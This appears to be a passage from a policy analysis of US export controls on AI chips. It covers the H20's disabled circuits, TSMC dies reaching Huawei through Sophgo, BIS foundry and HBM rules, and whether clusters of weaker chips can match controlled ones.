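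If the count is right, 78 SMs with unrestricted tensor cores would do about 585 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost exactly four times the H20's 148 trillion. Since each SM has four tensor cores, Nvidia may have left only one of them working, or slowed all four to a quarter of their speed. Tencent Technology called the method inconclusive and guessed that Nvidia had masked off redundant units. The difference matters because a disabled core probably depends on a fuse, while a throttled one may depend on a setting that somebody could change.

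Speed tests can show whether a particular H20 has been made faster. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured 8-bit arithmetic on a working cluster of 16 H20s and got 89% of the rated peak, or about 263 trillion operations per second. Real programs rarely get much closer to the peak. If a suspect H20 reached 400 trillion, well above the rated peak, somebody would have restored part of it.

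A teardown can confirm the size of the die and which circuits are physically present, but finding a blown fuse takes much finer work. Even after finding one, an examiner needs Nvidia's design documents to tell whether hardware or firmware acts on it.

### What an owner could regain

The table shows the H20's estimated TPP after different kinds of restoration, assuming 78 active SMs. The clock estimate assumes the generous 20% increase considered earlier.

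| What the owner regains | TPP | Share of the H100's TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,368 | 15% |
| 20% higher clock | 2,840 | 18% |
| SMs up to the H100's 132, tensor limit still in place | 4,010 | 25% |
| Full tensor speed in the 78 active SMs | 9,350 | 59% |
| Both, as in the H100 | 15,824 | 100% |
| Both, with all 144 SMs | 17,260 | 109% |

With 87 active SMs, the third and fourth rows would be about 3,590 and 10,430, and the other rows would not change. In either case, the tensor limit matters more than the missing SMs. Restoring 54 SMs while the tensor limit stays in place would leave the chip in the milder tier, 3A090.b, with a quarter of an H100's score. Lifting the tensor limit alone would quadruple the score and put the chip well into 3A090.a.

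The power supply would also limit a full restoration. The H20 is rated at 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700. By the cube rule, a fully restored H20 held to 400 watts could run at about 83% of the H100's clock speed, for a TPP of around 13,100. That is still 5.5 times the TPP of the H20 as sold, so an H20 whose locks fail could recover far more performance than a slowed gaming card.

Restoring the chip's arithmetic speed would help mainly with training and reading long prompts, since memory limits text generation. Liu calculates that the H20 can do about 74 operations per byte fetched from memory, while the H100 can do about 590. Generating text for 64 users at once needs only about 11 operations per byte, and reading prompts needs around 1,000. Liu estimates that 16 H20s running at half their peak would take at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,000-token prompt into a large DeepSeek model,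 while 16 H100s would take about 38.

In *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), LMSYS, a group that develops open software for running AI models, measured text generation on a version of Nvidia's H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory and on the much newer B300. The B300 had about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed in the number formats each chip used, but it generated text for a single user only 1.42 times as fast, at 384 tokens per second against 271.

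Chinese operators have certainly wanted the H20's missing arithmetic speed. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs H20s at very large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant's engineers rewrote the chip's math routines for gains that were often 5–10%. In August 2026 LMSYS was still reporting similar work, including a change that cut the wait for the first word by 11%. If these engineers had known how to lift the tensor limit, they could have had four times the arithmetic speed without rewriting anything. Somebody may have lifted it in secret, but the operators with the most H20s and the most to gain appear to be working within the limit.

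## Checking whether small dies can be packaged into a controlled chip

Someone who orders bare dies from a foundry can package several that each score below the thresholds of ECCN 3A090 into a chip that scores above them, without raising a clock speed or bypassing a fuse. They can add as much silicon as the package will hold, whereas the owner of an H20 can try to re-enable its disabled circuits but cannot add silicon to it.

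The usefulness of a chip packaged from small dies depends on how fast the dies can exchange data, and the designer has to plan for that before the foundry makes them.

### How companies join dies

The cheapest way to connect dies is through the substrate, the small laminated board at the bottom of a package. Its wires are coarse, so few fit along the edge of a die. A packaging company that needs more can mount the dies on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with much finer wiring. TSMC sells this as CoWoS, and Nvidia uses it to connect the H100 to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Large interposers are expensive, so Intel and some others embed small silicon bridges in the substrate, only where two dies meet.

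Each die also needs a die-to-die link, a strip of circuits along its edge that sends and receives signals over those wires. Nvidia's Blackwell processors have two large dies and a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, 5 in each direction. That is fast enough for each die to read its neighbour's memory at full speed, about 4 terabytes per second, so programmers can treat the pair as one big processor.

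The Ascend 910C, an AI processor from the Chinese technology group Huawei, also has two dies but a much slower link between them. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that the link carries 270 gigabytes per second in each direction. Each die reads its own memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, about six times as fast as it can read its neighbour's. Programmers have to treat the 910C as two processors in one package and divide the work so that they exchange little data.

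Joining dies also uses power. Moving a bit across an interposer takes roughly half a picojoule (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), so a link that carries 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, per second uses about 40 watts. Wires within a single die use less power to move the same data.

Small dies have better yields. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, as in the earlier example, 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies have no flaw, compared with 67% of 400-square-millimetre dies. A maker who tests the small dies first can join only good ones. But joining can fail, which wastes two good dies and often the memory beside them. If a quarter of the packages failed, the effective yield would drop from 67% to 50%, removing most of the advantage over the large die's 45%.

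A buyer can't evade the controls by merging two finished chips. In an H20, the packaging company has already bonded the die to an interposer with HBM beside it, and nothing in Nvidia's public documents suggests that the die has a die-to-die link. Its ordinary links to other chips work as well between packages on a server board, so a shared package would add little. The risk comes from bare dies designed to be combined. A foundry engineer with permission to study the layout could look for a large die-to-die link along one edge with no declared partner, though many innocent designs use such a link to connect to a separate die for memory or input and output.

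The quality of the link makes no difference to the score, so the 910C's thin link costs its users speed without lowering its TPP.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, the single-die predecessor of the 910C. TSMC told the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. A year later TechInsights found TSMC dies in samples of the 910C, along with older HBM from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

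Nobody outside the companies and the US government has an exact count of the dies. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than 2 million and Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim of the RAND think tank estimated nearly 3 million, and SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. Allen's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The table converts these estimates into H100s, using the 910C's commonly quoted speed of 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

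| Dies from TSMC | 910Cs if packaging never failed | 910Cs at 75% survival | Equivalent in H100s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 | 607,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million | 880,000 |

One customer's order at one foundry may therefore have given China four to six times as much arithmetic capacity as the roughly one million slower accelerators that US companies lawfully sold there, assuming those were all H20s. The order was also far more than China could make itself at the time. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* assumed that SMIC, China's leading foundry, made 200,000 compute dies for the 910B in 2024. At that rate, SMIC would have needed 10 to 15 years to make as many dies as TSMC delivered, although other estimates of SMIC's output are higher.

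Each of the two dies in Huawei's 910C is over the control threshold by itself, so the 910C doesn't show that a company can get under a threshold by splitting a big chip into small ones. Huawei's engineers gave the speed of one die as 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and half of the commonly quoted package figure is 400 trillion. Either speed gives the die a TPP above 6,000. The die covers about 665 square millimetres, so its performance density is at least 9.

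| Item | TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 910C die | 6,016–6,400 | 9.0–9.6 | 3A090.a |
| 910C package | 12,032–12,800 | 9.0–9.6 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

If TSMC's dies performed like this, each one was in the strictest tier before it was packaged, and TSMC needed a licence to supply it to any Chinese customer. If the reports are right, the evasion consisted of misleading TSMC about who wanted the dies, and perhaps about how fast they were, though what Sophgo told TSMC about their speed is not public. Packaging gave Huawei a better product, but the breach would have been the same if Huawei had put every die into a single-die 910B.

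BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Tweakers, in a Dutch summary of the story, quotes an analyst as saying that TSMC might be liable because the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, and in a civil case it does not have to show that the company knew about the violation. SemiAnalysis valued the wafers at about $500 million, and twice that would account for the $1 billion figure. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating. No penalty or settlement appears to have been made public as of early December 2026.

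### From a red flag to a presumption

In October 2023, a year before TechInsights' discovery, BIS issued a rule that listed "red flags", circumstances that oblige a company to investigate before it ships. One red flag for foundries was any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever speed the customer claimed. A foundry that could not resolve its doubts was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

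The red flag suited finished AI processors much better than bare dies. On a 7-nanometre process, at about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a 665-square-millimetre die could have about 60 billion transistors. That exceeds the red flag's 50 billion limit, but the red flag also required HBM, which a bare die lacks until it is packaged. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the thresholds, and the red flag did not cover orders for those chips.

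In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. The presumption mainly affects foundries that send chips to designers or packagers, and it does not apply to finished servers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* treats it as an expanded licence requirement, because a company that can't rebut it has to follow all the rules for 3A090.a. The 2025 rule allowed three kinds of rebuttal:

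1. The designer has official standing. BIS approved 33 designers at the outset, among them Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Other designers count as "authorized" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that are mostly US allies, have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to let the foundry report on them.
2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
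3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list, which began with 24 names, gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the 30 billion limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but it stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM. The rule's preamble gives no figure for 2028, when the higher limit presumably stays at 35 billion.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. Leaving part of a die empty doesn't lower the count, and the foundry can calculate it without opening the customer's design file.

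For authorized designers, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with the products, the quantities and a completed vetting form. The form's questions include whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag.

### A die that passes alone

Suppose a designer orders a 250-square-millimetre die on a 7-nanometre process, with a TPP of 1,500. Its performance density is 6.0, so, like the chiplet scored earlier, it falls outside both tiers only because its TPP is below 1,600. The table shows the results when a packaging company combines several of these dies with HBM.

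| Dies in the package | TPP | Tier | Approximate transistors | 2023 red flag | Under 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | Neither | 23 billion | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3A090.a | 46 billion | No | No |
| 4 | 6,000 | 3A090.a | 91 billion | Yes | No |

The two-die package is in the strictest tier, but a foundry relying on the 2023 red flag's threshold of 50 billion transistors would have had no reason to ask about it. The 2025 rule considers the transistor count of the finished package, so the foundry has to know who will package its dies. If the customer uses a packager that BIS has not approved, the transistor count can't be used to clear the dies, and the foundry needs a licence unless the designer has official standing.

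If this rule had been in force when Sophgo placed its order, TSMC would have had to apply for a licence whatever Sophgo said about the die's speed or its buyer. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could be neither approved nor authorized, and a single die had about 60 billion transistors, double the limit.

A transistor count is still only a rough substitute for a score. On the newer process that TSMC uses for the H100, 30 billion transistors take up about 215 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density, a chip of that size would have a TPP of about 4,200 and fall well inside 3A090.a. A foundry that knew the true score would have to go by it, but could not learn it from the transistor count alone. BIS judged it "very unlikely" that a chip below the 30 billion limit is an advanced AI chip. That is fair for the products now on sale, most of which are much bigger, but it may not stay true once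 designers aim just below the limit, as Nvidia's engineers did with each earlier threshold.

### What changed in 2026

The January 2025 rule gave authorized designers until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. A week before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended it to 31 December because both applicants and the officials processing their applications needed more time. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers. An authorized designer that applies on the last day stays authorized for 180 days, until the end of June 2027.

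John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, doubted that anyone was enforcing the rule. *美共和党要员促政府堵漏洞 防先进晶片流向受制裁中企*, a Reuters story in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, reports that he wrote to the Commerce Department's head of export controls on 6 August. He warned that another case like Sophgo's would become much more likely if TSMC and other foundries concluded that the rule did not bind them. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that he wanted the government to make sure that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers".

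The Reuters story also says that the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. That can't be quite right, because BIS was still amending the rule's deadlines eleven months later. The description better fits the AI Diffusion Rule, another Biden-era rule from the same week. Foundries may well have been confused too. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear after May 2025 which of the older requirements still applied.

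The rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the presumption. It closed the transistor-count routes to designers whose location or ultimate parent is in a country for which advanced chips already required a licence, or in one of the five countries the rule added, which include Malaysia and Singapore. According to the National Law Review, these designers generally need BIS approval or must qualify as authorized. Foundries must check both the designer's location and its parent's, since either can close the route.

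Chinese designers cannot be approved or authorized. On the law firms' reading, a foundry now needs a licence to ship a Chinese company any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, however small. A separate provision requires a licence for 3A090.a chips going to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers are among those who can't be authorized, so the ones without approval face immediate disruption.

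The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the purpose as stopping Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies abroad. Such oversight addresses the Sophgo problem more directly than a transistor limit does, although foundries still have to find out who really owns their customers.

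### Industry's objections

The companies' main complaint is that the presumption covers far more than AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports, citing Nikkei Asia, that TSMC held several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them against the new rule. A source told Nikkei that the rule covers processors for smartphones and self-driving cars, and that the delays would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed the pause. The number of shipments and the length of the delay are not public.

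Transistor counts support the complaint about older processes. A 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 100-square-millimetre television chip has about 3 billion, a tenth of the limit. Even the largest die a foundry can print on that process has fewer than 25 billion. Until November, an approved packager could clear such a chip with a one-line attestation. A Malaysian start-up that designs television chips has lost that option, although its product could not come close to matching an AI processor.

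According to 이, the Korean packaging industry has a related worry that Samsung's foundry and its Korean partners may lose business. Approved packagers could process orders from third-country designers quickly because their own statement about a chip was enough to clear it, but that is no longer true for many customers.

BIS has answered some of this, mostly in advance. When it wrote the presumption in January 2025, it said it was responding to earlier commenters, who had commonly asked for clear guidance on how to check a customer's claims. It expected little burden because only a few foundries can make chips in 3A090.a, and designers in Taiwan and the listed countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It also promised that a designer whose application failed would face no new licence requirement as a result. The trade association SIA (2025) still devoted one part of its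 comments that March to questions about the foundry provisions. The extra eight months in 2026 were a concession to applicants.

Those assurances fit the November version less well. An unapproved designer in Singapore now has a problem it didn't have in October. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so it has not yet given a considered reply to the latest objections. It could answer the strongest one by restoring the count route for packages with no HBM and, say, fewer than 10 billion transistors. A shell company could gain very little AI performance that way.

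### Memory for the package

The package also needs HBM. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created a control on HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An early HBM2 stack delivers about 256 gigabytes per second from 92 square millimetres, a density of about 2.8. HBM2E, the kind in the 910C, reaches about 4.2, and HBM3 about 6.8, so the control covers essentially every generation in current use.

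The controls have exceptions for manufacturers that use foreign packaging plants. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes one for memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which in practice means old HBM2. A company from the United States or a partner country has to ship the memory directly to the packaging site, and must report any red flag that it can't resolve within 60 days. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes a temporary general licence that allowed HBM shipments to any destination if the memory ended up in a product other than an advanced computing chip.

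The HBM control came late for the TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910C packages at eight stacks each. Even 2.9 million dies, at two per package, would use only 11.6 million stacks. On those figures, Huawei would run out of TSMC dies before it ran out of memory, and the HBM control would start to constrain it only when it needed memory for dies from SMIC.

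SemiAnalysis also reported that HBM was still reaching China after the ban inside finished packages, which the memory control exempts if their dominant function is processing. It said that some packages contained HBM2E and a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, and that buyers in China removed the memory for use elsewhere. There appears to be no public figure for how many stacks survive removal, and the companies involved have not had to answer the allegation in court.

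If the report is accurate, the packages arguably never met the exemption, since a token processor next to a lot of expensive memory is hardly the package's dominant function. An official could test this by comparing memory bandwidth with TPP. The H100 has about 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per point of TPP, and the H20, an unusually memory-rich chip, has about 1.7. A package with a ratio of 20 or 50 would have far more memory than its processor could use, and its exporter should have to explain why. The report also gives BIS a better reason to watch old 16-nanometre chips than their speed, but only when the package contains HBM.

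Design software is another possible control point, because designing a multi-die package requires tools that lay out the dies together and check that their contacts match. American companies supply most of the leading tools. The December 2024 rule clarified the controls on software keys, which unlock such tools, and added three software entries, 3D992 to 3D994. ArentFox Schiff presents those entries as part of the controls on chipmaking equipment, so they may not cover chiplet-design software, depending on their exact wording. Even if they do, they would have little effect on Huawei, which lost access to American design software years ago and said in 2023 that it had developed its own tools for 14-nanometre and older processes. A small Chinese designer without the engineers to do the same would find a software control much harder to cope with.

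Adding memory doesn't always require a chip package. Workshops in China have moved the processor of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card onto new circuit boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, double the original amount, and sold the cards for AI work. Sellers have also offered the RTX 4090 D with 48 gigabytes. Its processor is unchanged, so its TPP stays just below the threshold.

The extra memory lets one card run larger models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes and has to be split between two ordinary 24-gigabyte cards. The rebuilt card holds the whole model with 13 gigabytes to spare. It can generate a token for one user in about 35 milliseconds, the time it takes to read the model from memory once.

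Adding memory to a 4090 D that Nvidia sold lawfully in China does not give the owner controlled performance, so it is hard to call evasion. With an ordinary 4090, which needs a licence or an exception for China, the likely offence is shipping the card, not adding the memory. BIS could add memory capacity to the thresholds, but a limit on the card as sold would not stop a workshop from adding memory later. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory, which is much easier to buy than HBM.

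## Counting many weaker chips together

A buyer who can't get a controlled chip can also buy several weaker ones and connect them with ordinary server boards and network cables. This doesn't require lifting a chip's limits or misleading a foundry, and the cluster is lawful if each sale is. Whether it undoes the controls depends on how much speed is lost when more chips share a job, and on whether officials count chips one at a time or in total.

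### The older rule, which adds processors up

ECCN 4A003, a much older entry than 3A090, covers digital computers and scores the whole machine. Since 2006 it has used a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). The classifier takes each processor's peak number of 64-bit operations per second (R), multiplies it by a weight (W) and adds up the results:

APP = sum of W × R

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind found in older supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. Recent editions of the list set the limit at 70 "weighted teraflops", or trillions of weighted operations per second. The entry also covers circuit assemblies designed to raise a computer's total above the limit by adding processors.

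Even a rule like this leaves a gap, because a buyer can link separate computers after the sale. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, called the controls on individual computers ineffective because countries could cluster many uncontrolled machines to reach the performance the rules were meant to deny them. People now make the same objection to AI chip controls.

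4A003 does little to restrict AI clusters because it counts 64-bit operations, which AI models rarely use. An H100 does about 34 trillion of these operations per second, so a server with eight H100s has an APP of 82 at the lower weight, which is over the limit of 70. An H20 does only about 1 trillion, so a machine would need 234 H20s to pass the limit. That machine would have as much 16-bit computing power as 35 H100s.

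BIS wrote 3A090 and 4A090 around the single chip instead. This makes the rules much easier to apply, because a maker can classify a chip once, before it knows who will buy it, whereas a total depends on what the buyer does later. A limit on totals would also catch harmless products. Apple advertises about 35 trillion operations per second for the AI circuits in recent iPhones, which gives a TPP of 280 if the operations are 8-bit, so a box of 18 phones would score above 4,800.

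The drawback of the single-chip test is that it gives BIS no control over how many chips a customer buys. The density limit makes weak chips more expensive to build but doesn't cap their number.

### Seven H20s for one H100

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an H20 has 2,368, so it takes 6.7 H20s, or seven whole chips, to match one H100's arithmetic speed. Ten chips with a TPP just under 1,600 would also match it. The nearest real product is Nvidia's L2, with a TPP of about 1,540, and ten of them fall 3% short. The table uses commonly quoted specifications.

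| | One H100 | Seven H20s | Ten L2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined TPP | 15,824 | 16,576 | 15,400 |
| Combined memory (GB) | 80 | 672 | 240 |
| Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 28 | 3 |
| Link from each chip to the others (GB/s) | Not needed | 900 | About 64 |

The seven H20s look better than the H100 on everything in the table. The ten L2s look roughly equal to it, except that they can communicate with each other only over the slow connection through the host computer.

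In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* estimated that Chinese operators would need 380,000 to 770,000 H20s to replace 115,000 H100s, even if performance scaled perfectly. The upper figure assumes that an H100 is 6.7 times as fast as an H20, which is correct when both chips use the same number format. The lower figure assumes a ratio of 3.3, which is probably a mistake, since dividing the H100's 16-bit speed by the H20's 8-bit speed gives that number. The better estimate is therefore 770,000.

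### What the sum leaves out

Adding up TPP assumes that chips lose no time waiting for data from each other. Each of the eight H100s in a server can exchange data with the others over NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. Matching their total TPP takes 54 H20s, which need seven servers, and the network between servers typically gives each chip about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, a ninth as much.

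Suppose each step of a training run takes 200 milliseconds of arithmetic, and each chip then has to send 4.5 gigabytes. Sending that takes 10 milliseconds over NVLink and 90 over the network. The step takes 210 milliseconds on the H100s and 290 on the H20s, or 38% longer, although the two clusters have the same TPP. This is close to a worst case, because programmers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a server, and the difference shrinks for very large training runs, where H100s also have to use the network. Even so, a cluster's speed depends on how much arithmetic each fast-linked group of chips can do, as well as on the total.

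Chips also break. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. A cluster of H20s with the same TPP would have about 109,000 chips. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, there would be one every 28 minutes. If each took ten minutes to recover from, the H100 cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the H20 cluster about 36%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because H20s run cooler and good software, which someone would have to write, can replace a faulty chip without stopping the whole cluster.

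Seven H20s cost about $84,000 at the $12,000 price quoted earlier, compared with roughly $25,000 for one H100. They also draw up to 2,800 watts, compared with up to 700 for the H100, which adds about $1,100 a year in electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price of the chips therefore matters far more than the electricity bill, though a site with a limited grid connection may run out of power first.

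All these penalties apply to work that needs a lot of arithmetic, like training and reading prompts. For generating text, you don't need seven H20s to match an H100, because one is about as good.

### Tencent and DeepSeek

The clearest case of a large model trained on chips below the line is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. *Whack-a-Chip* cites Tencent's own documentation, in which the company says it trained the model on H20s. The training script is set up for eight-chip servers that write directly into each other's memory over a fast network, and it uses software that splits the model's parameters among all the chips.

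Tencent doesn't appear to have said how many H20s it used, but its published figures allow an estimate. It trained on about 7 trillion tokens. The model has 389 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 52 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed, which is typical of a well-run training job, either 5,000 H20s or 750 H100s would have needed 98 days.

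That is a practical project for a company of Tencent's size, but a modest one. Meta used about 17 times as much arithmetic to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out a few months earlier, and matching that in 98 days would have taken some 87,000 H20s. Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company can link thousands of weak chips and train a competitive model, but much weaker evidence that it could do so with tens of thousands.

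DeepSeek's V3 is a different test, because the H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed and lost only link speed. The 2,048 H800s that trained it have the same total TPP as about 13,700 H20s. DeepSeek reported that the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours to process 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters. That works out to 343 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the run reached 17% of that peak.

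Because the links between chips were slow, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors to manage traffic between them. This used 15% of each chip's general-purpose capacity and a good deal of engineering time, which the sum doesn't account for.

Tom's Hardware also says that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on 50,000 chips, 30,000 of them H20s, but gives no source. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model it built R1 from, on 2,048 H800s. The 50,000 may be an estimate of all the chips the company had. If so, H20s would have made up 60% of its chips but only 18% of its TPP.

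### Huawei's answer: more chips, faster links

Huawei has gone furthest in making up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C processors into one fast group. Nvidia's comparable rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 Blackwell chips, each about three times as fast as a 910C. According to SemiAnalysis, the Huawei system does about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and the Nvidia rack 180, so the Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast with 5.3 times as many chips. The Huawei system draws about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack 145, so Huawei's uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. It also needs thousands of optical modules to carry signals between its 16 cabinets.

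The links seem to work. Huawei's engineers reported that bandwidth between servers in the system was within 3% of the bandwidth inside a single server. When they ran a large DeepSeek model, the 910C generated more text per unit of rated computing power than the H100 and H800 did in published results. The engineers chose that comparison, so it deserves some caution. Huawei also reported in May 2025 that about 6,000 Ascend processors reached 30% of their peak performance while training a model with 718 billion parameters, not far below DeepSeek's 35%.

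Huawei has since gone further in this direction. In September 2025 it announced a system of 8,192 Ascend 950 processors, due in late 2026. Each has a TPP of about 8,000, lower than the 910C's 12,800, but its links to other chips are about two and a half times as fast. A company that can't make the best chips may do better to focus on connecting weaker ones.

Even one die of a 910C is in the strictest US tier, so none of these chips is below the US threshold, and they are evidence only on the engineering question. A group of weaker chips can match a group of stronger ones if somebody builds links as good as Huawei's. A buyer of H20s cannot do this, because Nvidia's design fixes how many of them can be connected by fast links.

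### What Chinese companies bought in 2026

Chinese companies bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for a shortage of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, citing the Financial Times. The article mainly mentions the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090. The full RTX 5090 scores about 6,700, so the ones bought lawfully were presumably the version for China. If every card scored just under 4,800, a million of them could do about as much arithmetic as 300,000 H100s.

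The cards were useful mostly for simple work such as prefill, which fits their high arithmetic throughput and rather low memory bandwidth. An operator could use them to process prompts and use memory-rich chips like the H20 to generate the output. Combined TPP would understate how useful such a pair is.

Gaming cards work together less well than data-centre chips, partly by design. *Whack-a-Chip* explains that Nvidia's driver stops them from exchanging data directly, which slows communication between them. In June 2024 the American start-up Tiny Corp published a modified driver that removed this restriction on the RTX 4090. Owners can change such driver settings, and this one did not affect the card's score.

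The newest card, the RTX Pro 5500, has as many general-purpose cores as an RTX 5090 and 84 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia can ship it to China without a licence. Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million of them, worth about $70 billion at $11,000 each, according to Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. Nvidia will deliver about 1% of the order in the next few months and is expected to have delivered 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. Since the card needs no licence, each one presumably scores below 4,800, so 700,000 would equal at most 212,000 H100s. For now, Nvidia's production limits this route.

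Buyers still pay high prices for strong chips when they can get them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China. The price suggests that the rack is a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chips. Eight B300s have the same TPP as 182 H20s, which would have cost $2.2 million at the old price. If weaker chips were as useful as their combined TPP implies, few buyers would pay more for the B300s and also take the legal risk.

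### The B30A: half a chip at half the price

The argument about adding chips together became political in August 2025, when Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for China. A B300 has two large dies, and the B30A would have had one, giving it half the B300's processing power, memory and memory bandwidth.

That October, IFP argued that a Chinese company could buy two B30As for each B300 it wanted, at about the same total price. This is a much better bargain than buying seven H20s, each of which needs a whole H100 die. A B30A is half of a B300, so it uses half the silicon and keeps the same balance between arithmetic and memory.

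A pair of B30As would still fall a little short of a B300. The two dies in a B300 exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, while separate packages would have to use NVLink, which is several times slower, and would need more boards and cables. The difference would matter much less to a company training on 10,000 chips than to a programmer working on one, because the company already has to split the work among thousands of packages.

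Supporters of a sale mostly answered with other arguments. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that American companies should compete in China because Chinese developers would otherwise build on Huawei's chips. That may be a good reason to sell, but it has no bearing on whether two of the weaker chips equal one stronger chip.

The thresholds covered the B30A, which would have scored about 27,000 TPP, more than five times the limit, so Nvidia could not have sold it to China without a licence. In November 2025 the White House said it would not allow the sale. President Trump chose the H200 instead, and the policy that followed set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP, which excludes chips like the B30A. A company now needs 3.4 H200s to match the TPP of one B300, whereas it would have needed two B30As.

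### Twelve million TPP

Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what the country can use to train the most advanced models. It calls its numbers illustrative.

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 is aimed at this, so it counts chips together. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data centre gives a company from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". No licence exceptions apply, and officials review applications case by case.

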